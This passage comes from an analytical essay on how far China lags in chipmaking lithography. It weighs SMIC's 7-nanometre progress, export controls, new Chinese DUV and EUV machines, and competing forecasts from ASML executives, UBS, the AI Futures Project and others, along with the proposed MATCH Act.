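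Patel also wrote that ASML was profiting from the gap. The company was preparing to ship more than 400 immersion-class scanners a year, and it had set aside more than half of its planned DUV capacity for expected Chinese demand. Later sales were consistent with this direction. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that China took a majority of ASML's immersion systems in 2024. Wennink's company was therefore selling the machines that made the controls look hopeless. Wennink could still be right about what a tight ban would do, but the phone isn't evidence for his view, because SMIC had not faced a tight ban.

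The licensing history supports Patel. The December 2020 rule presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometres and below, and almost no items meet that test. Industry sources told CSIS that factories can sometimes use over 90% of the same equipment for those nodes and older ones. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Washington approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. The Dutch licence requirement for newer immersion machines took effect on 1 September 2023, three days after the phone went on sale.

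The ban on EUV was in force throughout, so it is a fairer test, and the evidence is mixed. The controls did help SMIC. Until 2020 Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its 5-nanometre process. Once American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, it had to take its designs, money and demand for tens of millions of chips to SMIC. This is the mechanism Wennink had in mind, at least for chips.

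But CSIS dates SMIC's work on N+2 to early 2020 at the latest, before Huawei lost access to TSMC and SMIC was blacklisted. SMIC was also planning to develop an EUV process with European research labs, and ASML was about to ship it the machines. With them, SMIC might well have reached 7 nanometres sooner and gone further. Huawei went from a 5-nanometre chip in 2020 to a less advanced 7-nanometre one in 2023, which does not fit the claim that the restrictions accelerated progress.

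None of this is much evidence for or against Wennink's 15-year forecast, or his doubts in January 2022 that China could master top-end lithography alone, because both were about building the machines and SMIC had bought its machines. In 2023, industry experts told CSIS that all of China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7-nanometre factory needs. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC wants to make its chips entirely with Chinese equipment, but the Kirin chips show only how well its engineers use foreign machines. That skill could still help Chinese toolmakers indirectly, because SMIC now has engineers who can tell a fault in the machine from a fault in the process, as factory trials of a new scanner require.

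## China's own machines and the newer forecasts, 2024 to 2026

SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion machine in 2025. It came from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up founded around 2022 and owned by SiCarrier, a toolmaker with roots in Huawei. The machine is designed for 28-nanometre chips, most of whose layers need only one exposure. According to the AI Futures Project, the Financial Times reported the trial that September and gave 2027 as the earliest date for mass production.

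### Immersion DUV machines

Before Yuliangsheng, China's main hope was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a state-backed firm founded in 2002. It sold a 248-nanometre DUV machine in the early 2010s, took in about $50 million and withdrew the machine because too few chipmakers were interested. Its first 193-nanometre machine, a dry rather than an immersion model, reached the prototype stage in 2011 and has not sold commercially. In December 2023 a shareholder announced online that SMEE had a 28-nanometre machine, but promptly deleted the post.

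On 27 July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines. The company planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT as the first buyers. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital, and has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

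The numbers look more like an extended trial than the mass production Reuters' source described. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025. Five machines are less than 4% of that, and 20 are about 15%. Reuters' source also said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), distinguished delivering a machine from qualifying it for production around the clock, all year.

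Reuters expected the machines to be delivered at some point in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), published a day later, reports that Aishengna was already delivering the first five. Either way, the chipmakers still have to show that the machines work on real wafers. The AI Futures Project expected Yuliangsheng's planned 2027 machine to handle 28 nanometres and perhaps finer nodes, but with serious yield problems.

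DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that SMEE showed new machines in November 2026 and said that over 90% of the key components in its chipmaking models come from China. That percentage is a weak measure of independence from foreign suppliers, because the rest could include the lens or the laser. According to *ASML CEO当众泼冷水：就算撤走DUV工程师，中国晶圆厂照样转* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), SMEE's 28-nanometre immersion machine passed its acceptance tests in 2025 and entered volume production in 2026. This may be the Aishengna machine under another name.

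### EUV: a prototype, a light source and a suspicion

China's EUV work is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project in Shenzhen, in which Huawei was extensively involved, had built a prototype. According to the AI Futures Project's account of the story, the team used parts from older ASML machines, second-hand parts from ASML's suppliers, and components from Canon and Nikon. The prototype emits some EUV light but is still far from producing working chips. About 100 recent graduates take components apart to copy them, and earn bonuses for successfully reassembling them.

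Sources in the project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. Another former ASML scientist, Lin Nan, leads a light-source team at a Shanghai research institute. Seven industry experts surveyed by the American think tank CSET in 2021 rated skilled people about as important to China's toolmakers as investment, blueprints and access to equipment combined. ASML can do little when employees leave, because privacy law limits how it tracks former staff and contracts are hard to enforce in China.

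In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a prototype EUV light source. It claimed that 90% of the components were Chinese and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the prototype's performance falls far short of commercial requirements. ASML took eight years to make its prototype source bright enough for volume production, so Langdao Silex would have to be much quicker to meet its schedule. The light source is also only one part of a scanner, and it is the only part the company has built.

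Two Korean academics whom Jo interviewed suspect other reasons for the publicity. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China wants to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-funded projects have to show results and attract new money. The light source may work even if they are right, but both motives are reasons to wait for results on wafers.

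In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody had published supporting evidence by late July, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). ASML lists 314 running machines and 26 retired ones, none in mainland China (凤凰网, *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆*, 2026). The list comes from the company under suspicion. But a running EUV machine needs constant attention from ASML's engineers, so a missing one would be hard to overlook, though retired machines and loose parts would be easier to lose track of.

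### Why owning a machine is not enough

If a complete EUV machine had reached China, engineers there could have measured its parts and seen how they fit together. Gilli and colleagues accept that this could speed up work on individual components. But they estimate that the machine has about 700,000 parts, including those inside its subsystems, and each has to work despite the heat, vibration and contamination from its neighbours. A copied mirror could meet its specification on a test bench and still drift out of position beside the laser. Engineers at ASML and its suppliers learned to control such effects through years of failures, and they never wrote down much of what they learned.

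The machine would also need materials and equipment that only a few firms make. Photoresist for EUV comes mainly from Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for the equipment that applies and develops it, and Lasertec has nearly the whole market for inspecting masks with EUV light. These firms spent years adjusting their products to ASML's machine, and a Chinese scanner would need products adjusted to it. China is weak in such supplies even for DUV, where its producers supply less than 1% of the photoresist for 248- and 193-nanometre machines, according to the AI Futures Project.

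Someone also has to keep the machine running. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' factories, and each trains for nearly a year before working on a machine alone. Gilli and colleagues describe one engineer who felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose and so caught a fault that would have stopped the machine.

DUV machines offer a partial test of whether access to foreign equipment is enough for China to copy it. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024 and could take any of them apart, yet Gilli and colleagues judge that it has still not caught up with the immersion machines of the late 2000s. Access clearly wasn't enough, but for most of that time Chinese chipmakers could still buy the originals, so some of the failure reflects a lack of customers for Chinese machines rather than the difficulty of copying.

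### What the newer forecasts measure

Fouquet has given much the same estimate since he succeeded Wennink. In July 2024 he put China a decade behind the United States in chip technology (Lim, *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology*, 2024). That December he told the newspaper NRC that, because of the EUV ban, "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West" (Tom's Hardware). He repeated the range on podcasts in early 2025 (Chen, *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap*) and November 2026 (凤凰网, *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年*, 2026).

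Fouquet was talking about chips made without EUV, so his figure measures the lag in chips. It is too high as a description of 2024, because SMIC has so far trailed TSMC by only five or six years. But he used the future tense in the NRC interview, and the figure is plausible as a forecast of where the EUV ban leads. If SMIC first makes true 5-nanometre chips in volume in 2030, it will be ten years behind TSMC at that node.

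Fouquet's figure is a lag, so it can stay the same while China advances. If he had meant the time China still needed, repeating the figure after two years would imply that China had made no progress. Yet the headline of the November report presents the lag as another 10 to 15 years of catching up. Tom's Hardware adds to the confusion by saying that Chinese EUV machines will take "10 – 15 years at best", but this is the writer's own estimate.

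The AI Futures Project explains its method more fully than any other forecaster here. It forecasts when Chinese immersion DUV machines will enter large-scale commercial use at 7 nanometres, and when Chinese EUV machines will do so at 5 nanometres. It estimates each date in two ways.

One way to estimate when China will catch up is to add the time the global industry took to the year China started. TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018 came 30 years after Nikon's first DUV research machine in 1988. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Alternatively, the same TSMC production came 27 years after ASML's first 248-nanometre machine in 1991. SMEE had its equivalent machine in 2011, which gives 2038. For EUV, 23 years passed between the American-led consortium of 1997 and 5-nanometre production in 2020. China's start could be 2015, when an industrial plan made EUV a goal, or 2021,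 when Huawei took a central role.

The other way is to find the ASML machine most similar to China's latest and add the time ASML took to advance from that point. The study matches Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a 7-nanometre-capable model eight years after that, and TSMC was using such machines in volume 11 years after 2007.

| | From the industry's start | From the closest ASML machine |
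|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV at 7 nm | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV at 5 nm | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The two methods agree fairly well, but both rest on ASML's history and could be wrong for the same reason. The starting dates are also debatable. SMEE's first state programme failed and the government launched another in 2008; counting 30 years from then moves the earliest DUV date from 2032 to 2038. But TSMC's progress from node to node depended partly on what its customers would pay for, and a country that badly wants 7-nanometre chips doesn't have to wait for commercial demand.

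The AI Futures Project starts its forecast from these ranges. It thinks stolen designs, AI tools for writing software and a state fund with $48 billion to invest could make the dates earlier, while inexperienced suppliers could make them later. The study came out before the news about Aishengna, but that news makes little difference to the estimates. Even if Aishengna's machines already match the model ASML launched in 2009, the same arithmetic gives 2032 to 2035 for DUV, a year earlier than before.

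According to TNW, UBS compared patents for light sources and lasers and placed China about where ASML stood in 2004, 15 years before EUV entered mass production. Patents are an imperfect guide because a secretive state project may not file them, and a weak one may file many. In September 2026, a senior Zeiss manager also estimated China's lag at about 15 years for the most modern chipmaking equipment (*EUV-Lithografie-Technologie*, 2026). Rahmoune (2026), in *Machine EUV : la Chine aurait encore 15 ans de retard*, applies the manager's estimate to EUV specifically.

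| Who and when | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fouquet, December 2024 to November 2026 | Chip lag without EUV | 10–15 years |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines; pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Volume use of Chinese DUV at 7 nm; of EUV at 5 nm | 2032–2038; 2037–2044 |
| UBS, 2026 | High-volume manufacturing of immersion DUV; a viable EUV machine | In 2–5 years; not within 10 |
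| Zeiss manager, September 2026 | Tool lag in the most modern equipment | About 15 years |
| Langdao Silex, October 2026 | A commercial EUV light source | In 3–5 years |

Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are for different milestones, which the middle column lists. UBS is more optimistic about DUV than the AI Futures Project, but its forecast doesn't require the machines to make 7-nanometre chips. Patel's EUV forecast extends only to pre-commercial machines.

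Several of these forecasters have a financial interest in what they predict. ASML and Zeiss are partners in the EUV business and benefit when investors think a rival is far behind. Langdao Silex needs funding, which gives it a reason to offer a short estimate. UBS and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, sell their analysis to clients, which gives them a reason to be accurate but also to attract attention. The AI Futures Project does not sell lithography machines.

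### The tool lag

The AI Futures Project's dates also make it possible to calculate the tool lag at several stages.

| Stage | ASML | China | Tool lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 248 nm DUV machine sold | 1991 | 2011 (SMEE) | 20 years |
| First immersion machine with a customer | 2004 | 2025 (Yuliangsheng) | 21 years |
| Immersion machine comparable to Yuliangsheng's | 2007 | 2025 | 18 years |
| EUV demonstration machine | 2006–2008 | 2025 (Shenzhen) | 17–19 years |

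The first two rows compare events, while the others depend on the study's judgement of how good the Chinese machines are. The Shenzhen prototype might be better matched with something less advanced than ASML's demonstration machines, because those did not depend on parts from a rival's products.

All four lags are longer than Fouquet's 10 to 15 years, as one would expect, since SMIC can make chips on imported machines. The lags have changed little since 2011, so Chinese toolmakers seem to have advanced at roughly the pace ASML did, even though they, unlike ASML, had finished machines to study.

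### The MATCH Act and whether pressure works

The MATCH Act would test Wennink's argument that bans would drive China to build its own machines. It would stop ASML from selling immersion DUV machines to China and servicing those already there. It would also push the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own rules or face American restrictions on their equipment. In late November 2026 Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, while the Dutch government lobbied against it, according to 凤凰网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机：出口老一代的，中国就不加速创新* (2026).

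ASML's current leaders make almost the same argument as Wennink. Dassen said in October that the act would speed up Chinese development (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Fouquet compared China to someone left in a desert without food: "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" (Global Times). He would rather keep selling older machines so that China stays behind and dependent. ASML expects about €9 billion of revenue from China in 2026, a fifth of its total, so it has as much reason to oppose the bill as Wennink had to oppose earlier rules.

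Wennink told Dutch radio in July 2024 that the chip dispute was being conducted "on the basis of ideology" rather than facts or numbers. He said he had lobbied Western governments against tight controls and had also complained to senior Chinese politicians about the protection of ASML's intellectual property. Lim's account of the interview does not mention any change to Wennink's 15-year estimate.

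The order of events is the best evidence for the argument. Fouquet says ASML held close to 100% of the Chinese market for nearly 30 years, and for much of that time SMEE had state support but hardly any customers for its chipmaking machines. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020. SiCarrier was founded in 2021, Yuliangsheng in about 2022 and Aishengna in 2023, and SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine by 2025. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that American controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography".

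That is good evidence that pressure creates customers, but weaker evidence that it speeds up the engineering. Before the controls, the tools lagged by about 20 years, and the lag is about the same now. But only the last few years of work have been done under pressure, so a faster pace might not show yet.

The MATCH Act would add to the pressure by removing the ASML machines that Chinese factories still prefer. It could also slow Chinese toolmakers, who need to test their scanners in working factories that depend on ASML machines for most other layers. Fouquet argues that a service ban would not stop the machines from running, since other technicians would soon take over the repairs. If so, China would lose little output and gain repair skills that help it build scanners. Otherwise, the ban would hurt Chinese chip production and slow the scanner trials. ASML earns steady income from servicing,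 so his claim deserves some skepticism, but he is describing DUV machines, which Chinese factories have run for years, not EUV machines, which they have never had.

The 20 machines Aishengna plans for 2027 should make the answer clearer. If Chinese chipmakers take them all and use them in production while they can still buy ASML's, fear of future bans is already enough to make them accept a worse product. If they leave the machines unused until Congress acts, ASML's warning about the bill will look stronger.
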